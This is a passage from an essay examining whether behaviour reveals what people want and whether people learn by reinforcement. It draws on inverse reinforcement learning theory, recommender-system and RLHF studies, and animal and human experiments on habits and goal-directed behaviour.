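Since people don't always choose what is best for them, most of these methods assume a noisy chooser. In the usual version, called Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in physics, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

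e^(β × expected utility)

Utility is a number for how much the person wants an outcome, and β measures how consistently they choose what they want. When β is 0, the choice is random, and when β is large, the person almost always chooses the option with the highest utility. For two options, this rule is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in utility multiplied by β.

Inverse RL explains the woman's walk by a hidden goal. This conflicts with the sufficiency claim and departs from strict behaviourism, since Watson wanted psychologists to leave desires out. A logical behaviourist could reply that her "utility" is only a compact description of her tendencies. Economists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising a utility, which fits this reading. But engineers who want to help her when she makes a mistake need more than a description, because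 they treat her goal as something her behaviour can fall short of. They reject the sufficiency claim but still rely on the evidence claim, because her acts are their only evidence of the goal.

### Opposite wants, identical behaviour

The noisy-choice rule depends only on β multiplied by the gap in utility, so different people can produce the same choices.

| Consistency β | Utility of A minus utility of B | Product | Chance of choosing A |
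|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| −1 | −2 | 2 | 88% |

A person with β at −1 prefers B but reliably picks the wrong option. Observing a thousand more of this person's choices would not reveal the error, because all three rows predict the same choices. Engineers exclude the last row by assuming, without evidence from the data, that β is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this result. They split a person into a reward function, which covers everything the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to work out both. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and outputs the observed behaviour.

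Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- At every moment the person wants to do exactly what they then do, so they never make a mistake.
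- At every moment the person wants to avoid what they then do, so they always fail.

Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and each of these explanations adds only a line or two of code to that. Reversing an explanation also leaves it almost exactly as simple. If a sensible account describes someone who wants health and sometimes makes mistakes, then an account with the opposite wants and an inverted planner describes someone who wants illness but generally acts to avoid it. Both accounts fit the same behaviour.

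The proof covers any programming language that can express these small operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, arguing that it must record the details of every human bias. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The objection to the evidence claim doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the reversed account already shows that behaviour and simplicity together don't establish what a person wants.

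They illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards. These goals are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same call. An observer could tell which goal she had by seeing whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's manner, but that requires evidence about her thinking as well as her actions.

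Humans interpret each other and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A positive β is one such assumption, but it misleads when people err systematically. If a man keeps forgetting to cancel a gym membership, software that models all errors as random will infer that he likes paying for it.

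Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a richer assumption, resource rationality, under which many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. A system built on this assumption would allow for mistakes in hurried choices and give more weight to choices made after long thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. It would probably rule out the possibility that a person wants to be ill but reliably acts against that aim, since a shortage of time does not make people reliably pursue the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea but thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

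The theorem shows that the evidence claim is false as stated, because behaviour alone is not sufficient evidence of what people want. Behaviour may still be good evidence for someone who makes ordinary assumptions about people, depending on how often, and where, people act against what they want.

### Longer sessions, smaller benefits

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) begin *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. In their model, a user has an impulsive "system 1", which moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting, and a reflective "system 2", which compares the visit with other uses of the time. The researchers count only system 2's preferences as what the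 user really wants.

Suppose each item is worth 2 to system 2 while its interest lasts, and the time spent on any item costs 1. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the user can leave only when an item fails to tempt system 1, and each item tempts system 1 with probability p. On average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = 1/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

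| Lasting interest q | Temptation p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the user who gains 9 from the one who gains 1. If it can lengthen sessions only by making content more tempting, sessions are longest when a visit is worth nothing to the user. If the content becomes any more tempting, the user, deciding with system 2, stops visiting, and use falls suddenly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then delete their accounts.

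The platform in the model is not greedy. It tries to make its users happy, but goes wrong because it measures their happiness by how much they use it. Temptation is not always bad, since tempting content can also be more valuable. But the conclusion rests on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It assumes that a person's reflective preferences represent what the whole person wants.

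### Clicks and considered wants

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) criticises recommender systems for their "narrow behaviorism" and distinguishes revealed preferences from considered preferences, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Researchers cannot observe those choices directly, so they usually ask people instead.

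In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about two sets of tweets. One set contained the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown the user first, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

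Both differences are small. The overall result gives some support to the claim that choices are evidence of what people want, since users judged a feed built from predicted engagement to be at least no worse. Behaviour was a misleading guide to what they wanted from political tweets. The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24.

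In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate news articles by how much they "actually" wanted to read them and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one kind of model on each set of ratings, then used the models to recommend one article to each participant in a new experiment. The main comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model would have recommended different articles. The ideal-preference model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the actual-preference model was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

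| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Participants in the ideal-preference group would also have paid slightly more for the service. The experiment is good evidence that readers can click on one article and later favour another. It doesn't show whether the click or the later judgement expresses what the reader wants, because people enjoyed the scandal more. Everybody also had to read the recommended article, whether they had chosen it or not. Khambatta and colleagues did not strictly compare acts with words, because both models learned from what people had said about their wants. People can evidently report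 that they are drawn to something they would rather not be drawn to.

More recent work suggests that some acts are much better evidence than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express values that the users ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

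Following, liking and reposting are also behaviour, and all three fitted people's values. Replies fitted them less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, presumably because people often reply in order to object. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, but they did not test this explanation causally. The data on users' own engagement are also limited to 961 acts by 149 people, and fewer than 7% of those acts were replies.

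People also change what they click on when they believe it will improve their later recommendations, according to the experiment and survey in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). Some try to help the algorithm, while others try to hide things from it. A user may skip a video he would enjoy because he doesn't want twenty more like it. His behaviour is still informative, but only to someone who knows what he believes about the algorithm.

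A large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues supports learning from choices. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that personalised rankings in the experiment brought consumers substantial gains over a uniform list of bestsellers, although some people gained much more than others. However, Donnelly and colleagues measured the gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists normally estimate this from choices, so the result largely presupposes revealed preference.

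### Stated wants are unreliable too

Economists have long preferred choices to statements as evidence of what people want, for reasons that still apply. Milli and colleagues note that what people say they want may not predict what they do, and that people may give the answer they think the researcher hopes for. For example, a participant who has just read an article about pensions may feel obliged to call it time well spent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

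Ranking by stated wants can also have unwelcome results. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But this came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. Even so, critics who object to ranking by engagement because it divides people can't assume that ranking by stated wants will solve the problem.

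RLHF raters have to decide what makes one option better. This difficulty remains even though they compare two answers side by side and have time to think, which may make RLHF seem safer than clicks or surveys. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a lottery. Winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way. A rater who judges outcomes and a rater who judges decisions can disagree even if they want the same things.

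The researchers taught participants a simple driving game in which each move lost a point, a coin earned a point and reaching the goal earned 50. The participants then chose between pairs of routes. Because the scoring never changed, any systematic difference between the groups came from how they used it to choose. One standard was the total points along a route (the assumption in most RLHF work), and the other was regret, which is how far a route fell short of the best possible decisions.

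Showing people either the total points or the regret for each route shifted their choices towards that number, in groups of about 40 people each. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers also shifted their choices, in groups of ten. When people learned the rule in one game and then rated routes in another, the training still had an effect for total points but not for regret, probably because calculating regret was tiring.

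Changing only the question had weaker effects. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted people's choices towards total points by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly shift them towards regret. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third standard significantly shifted choices towards regret instead. Each question group had only nine or ten people, so the exact pattern may not replicate.

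Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a way to improve RLHF. If the formula describes raters badly, developers can train raters to fit it, and in most of the experiments the software then learned a better reward function. The method is sensible when everyone agrees on the goal, as in a game with a fixed score. But it also means that a recorded choice depends on the rater's instructions as well as on what the rater wants. The experiments may not fully apply to chatbots, where raters usually judge a single answer and the difference between the standards mostly disappears. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which raters changed their answers because they knew that a machine would learn from them, and conclude that ratings are closer to survey responses than to observations of stable preferences.

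### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think better measurement would not be enough, because preferences are the wrong thing to build AI systems around. A preference ranks one option above another without including the reason, and a system that lacks the reason can't tell how the person would rank something new. Suppose a man chooses a film because a friend recommended it. Software that records only his choice may suggest more films by the same director, even though he cares about having something to discuss with the friend.

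Critics also argue that a single score can't represent everything people value. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. That person may find neither option better but not regard them as equal, since a slightly higher salary would not decide the choice. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it must treat one as better or the two as tied. Rewards that depend only on the present situation are also hard to apply to promises, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. Engineers can include the promise in the description of the present situation, but they have to know in advance that it matters.

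Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, which the affected people would negotiate and agree on. They accept that learning a reward from preferences works for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up their critique and adds that even methods designed to respect a range of views treat preferences as uniform and fixed. (Whether the systems themselves change people's preferences is a separate problem.)

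Part of this criticism does not apply to RLHF as developers practise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that raters often answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. A rater can judge that an answer about tax law is accurate without wanting to read it. That choice is a judgement of quality, and a developer can rely on it without believing that behaviour reveals desire. The claim about choices as evidence of desire applies better to systems that learn from clicks and visits.

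Agreed standards are also hard to measure. Developers must still ask people what a good assistant would do, and the answers can vary with the wording of the question as much as people's answers about films do. One advantage of agreed standards is that people can state their reasons for them and argue about those reasons, which are missing from a record of clicks.

### Possible repairs

Many platforms already predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use those predictions in their rankings. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that this can improve user retention. Rankings still rely mainly on engagement, partly because users click far more often than they answer surveys.

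Khambatta's experiment suggests a way around that shortage. The ideal-preference model predicted new participants' ideals without their being asked, using their reactions to 42 other posts and what it had learned from people who had stated their ideals. Behaviour can therefore be useful evidence of what people want on reflection, once researchers have enough statements of those wants to interpret it. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly recommend that platforms use small amounts of additional data to find out which content is like crisps and which is like salad, instead of treating all engagement as good or all of it as suspect.

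"System-2 recommenders" try to infer what users want without asking them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of their Twitter study, describe a version by Agarwal and colleagues that models when users return to a platform and uses this to judge whether its recommendations suit their deeper preferences. The reasoning is that someone scrolling may be acting on impulse, whereas someone who comes back the next day has had time to reflect.

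In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are some evidence of benefit, because system 2 alone decides whether to visit. But system 2 visits whenever the expected benefit is above zero, so a user who gains 1 returns, and so does a user who gains 9. A return shows that the visits are not making the user worse off, but it is little evidence of how much they help. The timing may reveal more if people come back sooner to things that helped them. Outside the model, though, people also open apps from habit or because a notification arrived, and LinkedIn's notification software is designed to prompt such visits. Return times are better evidence than clicks only if reflection usually governs the decision to return. Researchers could test this by asking people whether they were glad of their visits and checking whether return times predict the answers better than clicks do.

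## Whether people learn the way the models assume

Someone who opens an app every evening may have a reason each time, or may do it out of habit. The learning claim, that past consequences build up human behaviour, covers both cases if read loosely, because people notice what their actions lead to. Behaviourists meant something narrower, in line with Thorndike's law of effect, which doesn't require the learner to know what a response produces. Model-free RL agents are similar, because they keep no record of the outcomes that gave their actions value.

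Psychologists can test the narrow version by making an outcome worthless and watching whether the learner keeps acting to produce it. A learner that knows what its action produces can stop at once, while one that has only a strengthened response will carry on until further experience of the worthless outcome weakens that response.

### Learning without reward

In 1929 the American psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze. Some found food at the end from the first day. Others found none at first and seemed to learn little, but they quickly caught up once Blodgett supplied food. They had evidently learned the layout before getting any reward, which psychologists call latent learning.

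Edward Tolman, another American psychologist, took such results to show that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings and use it to find their way. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) compare this map to the model that a model-based agent learns. Such an agent can learn what leads to what without receiving any reward, then use that knowledge when a reward becomes available.

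Latent learning is a serious problem for the law of effect as a complete theory of learning, but less of one for behaviourism as a method, because Tolman inferred the rats' cognitive maps from how they ran. Philosophers and psychologists often present his 1948 paper on the subject as a break with behaviourism, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts the paper by interpreting it in terms of later psychology.

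### When a reward loses its value

Sutton and Barto use a small maze to show how the two kinds of learner differ. A rat turns left or right at a first junction, then again at a second, and ends in one of four boxes.

| Route | Reward |
|---|---|
| Left, then left | 0 |
| Left, then right | 4 |
| Right, then left | 2 |
| Right, then right | 3 |

After enough practice, both learners go left and then right. The experimenter then places the rat directly in the box at the end of that route, where it finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. A model-based learner changes its record of what the box contains, works out that turning right twice, for a reward of 3, is now the best route, and takes it on the next run. A model-free learner has values only for turns. It made no turns on its way to the box this time, so its values stay the same and it goes left again.

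The prediction-error rule described earlier shows roughly how long the mistake can last. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the rat always takes the turn with the higher value. The first turn's value moves halfway towards the best value stored at the next junction, and the final turn's value moves halfway towards the reward.

| Run | Value of first turn left | Value of first turn right | Value of final turn to the old best box | First turn taken |
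|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Left |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Left |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3 | 1.75 | Left |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.375 | Right |

The bad news reaches the final turn first and takes two more runs to bring the first turn below its rival.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, put real rats in a comparable position. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets and also received another food regardless of what they did. The researchers then removed the lever and made one group averse to the pellets by following them with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They made the control group equally averse to the other food. When they returned the lever, pressing it produced nothing, so the rats could not learn from pressing it that it now led to something unpleasant. The rats averse to the pellets still pressed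 less than the control rats, and according to Sutton and Barto they did so from the start of the test.

The control rats had also learned to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite or a bad memory of the chamber should have affected both groups. The most natural explanation is that the experimental rats knew pressing produced pellets, knew they no longer wanted pellets, and combined the two facts. Most researchers accept some version of this, although Sutton and Barto cite an argument by Donahoe and Burgos that model-free processes could produce the same result.

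Adams found a limit to this flexibility in 1982. He let some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before he made the pellets unpleasant. Afterwards, the rats with less training pressed much less, while the others pressed about as much as before, and if anything more vigorously. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the inflexible behaviour habitual. The neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested in 2005 that animals have both a planning process and a store of values, and act on whichever seems more reliable at the time. Planning works better early on because it needs less experience. With practice the stored values become accurate, while planning remains prone to errors from the map and from the shortcuts that make it manageable.

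The narrow learning claim therefore seems to fit rats that have practised one action hundreds of times, and many people have opened their favourite app far more often than that.

### Inborn limits on what reward can teach

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shop displays, tourist attractions and television commercials, using the methods of Skinner's laboratory. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) described recurring problems with this training.

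One raccoon had to pick up two coins and drop them in a box to get food. Instead it rubbed the coins together for minutes at a time and dipped them into the box without letting go. This habit got worse, although it never brought any food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after some weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't get enough to eat. Making the animals hungrier worsened the problem.

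Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards instinctive behaviour, even when this delays the reward. They rejected three assumptions that they thought behaviourists had made without saying so: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that an animal can learn any response to any stimulus about equally well. In an interview in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey interprets misbehavior of organisms*, Marian Breland recalled that critics among behaviour analysts, and at first Skinner too, thought the couple were abandoning the field.

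Some learning theorists offered an explanation instead of disapproval. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) noted that the animals' behaviour resembled Pavlovian, or classical, conditioning, in which an animal begins to respond to a signal that regularly comes before food, regardless of what the animal does. The coins came before food, so the raccoon began to treat them like food. This explanation keeps learning by association but no longer treats the law of effect as a complete account of learning, because the pigs kept doing something that made them miss meals. Sutton and Barto say that nothing in RL implies a blank slate, and that engineers have found it important to build in the kind of knowledge that evolution gives animals.

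The Brelands arranged the consequences and the animals still did something else, which also counts against a strong control claim. Their results make it unsafe to assume that a reward that works on one kind of behaviour will work on another, though we can't tell from them which human responses are easy or hard to strengthen.

### Dopamine and likes

Much of the evidence for reward learning in people comes from neuroscience. Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. In monkeys, many dopamine neurons fire when a squirt of juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a light reliably comes before the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice then doesn't come, they fire less. This pattern closely matches the prediction error δ in the learning rule. Researchers have since found similar signals in rodents and people.

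These recordings are good evidence that brains calculate something like a prediction error. They are weaker evidence about how people choose, because someone who plans also needs to notice when a prediction was wrong. Sutton and Barto doubt that an animal's brain has a single master reward signal like the one in an RL program.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether reward learning explains how people post on social media. They analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of whom used Instagram while the rest used three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated likes as rewards for posting, like the food an animal gets for pressing a lever in an experiment.

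Their model borrows from a theory of how fast animals press levers. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version, the effort cost is C/τ, where τ is the time until the next post, and the cost of waiting is Rτ, where R is the average rate at which likes have been coming in. The total is lowest when

τ = √(C/R)

so people should post sooner when likes are plentiful. If likes come in four times as fast, the best wait is half as long.

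Users posted sooner when their estimated rate of reward was high rather than low. The gap between posts was about 18% shorter on Instagram, or roughly eight hours, and 8%, 16% and 18% shorter on the forums. The learning model also described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a steady rate and ignores likes. However, Lindström and colleagues identified a group of users who seemed almost indifferent to likes.

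Records of real posts can't settle whether likes make people post more often. A gardener whose roses have just come out may post more often and also get more likes because the pictures are better. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The researchers gave each post either 0 to 9 or 10 to 19 likes. The gap between posts was 10.9% longer when posts got fewer likes. This is decent evidence that likes affect when people post, at least over a short session.

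Lindström and colleagues say their results support the popular picture of social media as a Skinner box for people. The results support the broad learning claim much better than the narrow one. A gardener who thinks "people are enjoying these, so I'll put up another tomorrow" would also post sooner when likes were plentiful. The formula for the best wait between posts describes what a sensible planner would do, and the study does not test whether people keep posting once they have stopped caring about likes. Earlier research gave mixed results. In one study that Lindström and colleagues cite, people whose posts received negative ratings went on to write worse posts, although learning theory predicted better ones.

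### Conditioning and belief

In his 1974 chapter *There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans*, the psychologist William Brewer argued that adults' beliefs explain their responses in conditioning experiments. Adults in these experiments usually work out what is going on. Someone who begins to sweat at a tone that comes before a shock may do so because they now expect the shock. Simply telling people that a shock is coming can produce the same reaction, as Cook and Harris reported in 1937.

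Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, developed this into a general theory. They argue that people learn how things are related by reasoning about what they perceive and remember, and so form beliefs such as "the tone means a shock is coming". On the traditional view, repeatedly experiencing two things together forms a link between them, so that one automatically brings the other to mind. Such a link only passes activity from one idea to another, whereas a belief can be true or false and specifies how the two things are related. In their theory, memory and perception still work unconsciously, but they supply material for reasoning and are not a separate system of learning.

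The difference has practical consequences. If a red badge on an app makes someone reach for the phone because of a learned link between the two, telling them the badge now marks only advertisements should have little immediate effect. If they reach for it because they believe a friend has written, the same information should stop them.

A 1985 experiment by Pierre Perruchet is hard to explain with the belief theory. People heard a tone that was followed at random, half the time, by a puff of air to the eye. After several puffs in a row, they expected the next tone to come without one, as a gambler expects a run of luck to end. Yet they blinked more at the tone after such a run, apparently because of the recent puffs and despite what they expected. Blinking is very different from choosing an app, but the result suggests that belief does not control everything people learn.

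Defenders of links also questioned whether the two theories are rivals. *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009) argues that reasoning needs an underlying mechanism, which a network of links could plausibly provide, so the theories may describe the same learning at different levels. *The truth and value of theories of associative learning* (2009) accepts that the belief theory has taught psychologists something, but argues that models based on links are still a useful source of ideas. Mitchell and colleagues replied in *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves* (2009) that the evidence still favours beliefs alone over a combination of beliefs and links. They challenged their opponents to specify the two systems clearly enough for others to test them.

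If associations and beliefs operate at different levels, critics of behaviourism can't conclude that the brain contains no associations just because people reason. Anyone who says that apps condition their users also has to show more than a change in behaviour after a reward, because a change in belief could produce the same behaviour.

### Trying to create habits in the laboratory

Adams's result with overtrained rats can also be tested in people. Until 2018, only one published study had shown that longer training makes people's behaviour less sensitive to a loss of reward, and it had 31 participants. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce the effect, with about 300 participants in all.

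In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it was safe. On average, the students cut their responses for the safe wrist by 74% and for the other wrist by 2%. Longer practice made no statistically significant difference.

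Two other experiments closely followed the original study. In Amsterdam, people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn for either one day, averaging 2,105 presses, or three days, averaging 11,407. Everyone then ate as much as they wanted of one snack and went back to the keys. Both groups pressed less for the snack they were tired of, and the data favoured no training effect by about 3.7 to one. But the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", so pressing may have felt more automatic even though it remained under their control.

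De Wit and colleagues warn against concluding too much from these failures to induce habits. Even longer training might have worked, and in every experiment people made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted. In both snack experiments, participants were also reminded each day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more, which may have kept their goals in mind. But the experiments do show that, under these conditions, habits don't form as readily in people as they seem to in rats.

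Later researchers had more success inducing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that people played in their daily lives. Longer training made them less sensitive to a loss of reward. But the most engaged players, who had received the most training and the most rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. This result is a problem for companies and critics who treat heavy use as a sign of habit, since some heavy users may simply care more about what they are getting.

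*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and they have not yet checked whether the task predicts people's habits outside the laboratory. Habits formed in the laboratory may differ greatly from everyday ones. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* discusses a study by Webb and colleagues in which people trained for five days to detect a target. Plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" disrupted the response they had learned, but such plans did not break smoking habits. Failure to create strong habits in a laboratory is therefore poor evidence that phones don't create them over several years.

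### Do people store values or plan?

Other researchers try to measure how much people rely on stored values and how much on planning. Suppose two buses leave from the same stop. Bus A goes to the coast seven times in ten and otherwise to the hills. Bus B does the reverse. You take bus A, it happens to go to the hills, and you have a wonderful day there. A model-free learner is now more likely to take bus A again, because the last trip on it went well. A planner is more likely to take bus B, because it usually goes to the hills.

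*Active inference and the two-step task* describes the two-step task, which has this structure but uses choices on a screen instead of buses. Researchers look at what people do after a rare transition. In many studies, people appeared to mix the two responses, which seemed to show that model-free learning influences human choices alongside planning.

The measure is sensitive to the task's design and instructions. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that fairly small design changes can make a purely model-free program look as if it were planning. In a 2020 paper, they argued that planners who misunderstand the task, as many participants do, can look as if they combine planning with model-free learning. When participants received a more detailed explanation, they relied mainly on planning, with little or no sign of simple model-free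 learning.

The task may partly measure mental capacity. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people with greater working memory (how much information a person can keep in mind at once) planned more, with a correlation of 0.41. A person who appears to act on stored values may want to plan but lose track. In the phone-game experiment, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour and not with habit. This makes it harder to equate habits with stored values, as many researchers have done since 2005.

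### Memory and repetition

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, challenges the idea that people gradually learn values from reward, even for the simple tasks where RL models fit best. She analysed seven data sets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. In most of the data sets, people saw between two and six different pictures, one at a time, and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each. People can simply remember the answers for two or three pictures, but with six they have to depend more on whatever slower kind of learning they have.

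Collins examined people's errors. Each picture has two wrong keys, and a person who learns from failure should avoid the one that has failed more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, they showed no sign of it in four of the five data sets that included that many. Late in learning, people in two data sets tended to repeat the error they had already made more often.

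Reward learning explains this pattern less well than a slow process that strengthens a response every time the person makes it, whether or not it was correct. Suppose a response has a strength of 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5, and the person makes that response and it is wrong. The strength falls to 0.25 under the ordinary rule, which counts an error as a reward of 0, but rises to 0.75 under Collins's rule, which counts every outcome as a 1.

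This slow process would be useless alone, because it would only repeat whatever the person happened to do first. With the help of working memory, the person picks the right key often enough for repetition to make it a habit. Collins's model fitted all seven data sets better than models that combined working memory with RL, including one data set from a task with unreliable feedback, which should have favoured gradual reward learning.

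Collins acknowledges that people may still learn by RL. A model with all three processes fitted her data less well but reproduced the pattern of errors, so reward learning may be present and play a larger part in other tasks. Choices in later tests, where working memory can't help, also look much as standard RL accounts predict. She also could not rule out every possible form of RL.

Still, a different method has pointed in a similar direction. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes programs that AI found to predict choices, including those of people who chose repeatedly among four options worth 1 to 100 points. At first the best program seemed to adjust the value of a chosen option gradually, but closer analysis showed that it was enough to replace the old value with the latest reward. If an option had paid 40 points and now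 paid 80, people acted as if it were worth 80, as they would if they just remembered the last result. The values of the options they had not chosen did change gradually, so the program kept some incremental learning.

Sutton and Barto have a more general defence. They use "reinforcement learning" for a family of methods that includes planning and models of the environment, and the direct strengthening of responses is only one of these methods. A model-based agent can show latent learning and respond to devaluation, so neither finding counts against RL in this sense. But this broad definition makes RL less informative as an explanation of people. If the term covers both habit and planning, saying that someone learns by reinforcement leaves open whether they will stop when the reward is no longer worth having.

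### What a user model has to get right

A user model, a system's prediction of how a person will respond to each thing it might show or say, can be accurate even if it is wrong about how people learn. Collins showed this by simulating a simple choice between two options. When working memory guided some of the choices, her habit process came to favour the better option much as an RL learner would, although it did not use rewards. In an ordinary two-option task, a researcher could fit an RL model to a person who learned this way, predict their choices well and still be wrong about what produced them.

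Similarly, LinkedIn's notification software can predict visits whether users are planning, remembering or repeating past behaviour. Its success is therefore no evidence that people learn the way the models assume, and evidence against that claim gives engineers little reason to expect their predictions to start failing.

The process matters when something changes that the records don't cover. Suppose a woman opens an app every evening to read her sister's posts, and her sister announces that she is leaving the platform. The woman will stop visiting or visit less often from that evening if she acts on what she knows, but will keep visiting for a while if she acts from habit. A model built from her past visits will predict that she keeps visiting in both cases, unless it has data on people who lost a similar reason to visit. Such errors matter more for an assistant of the sort Silver and Sutton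 propose, which would plan months or years ahead, because people's circumstances and beliefs are bound to change over that time.

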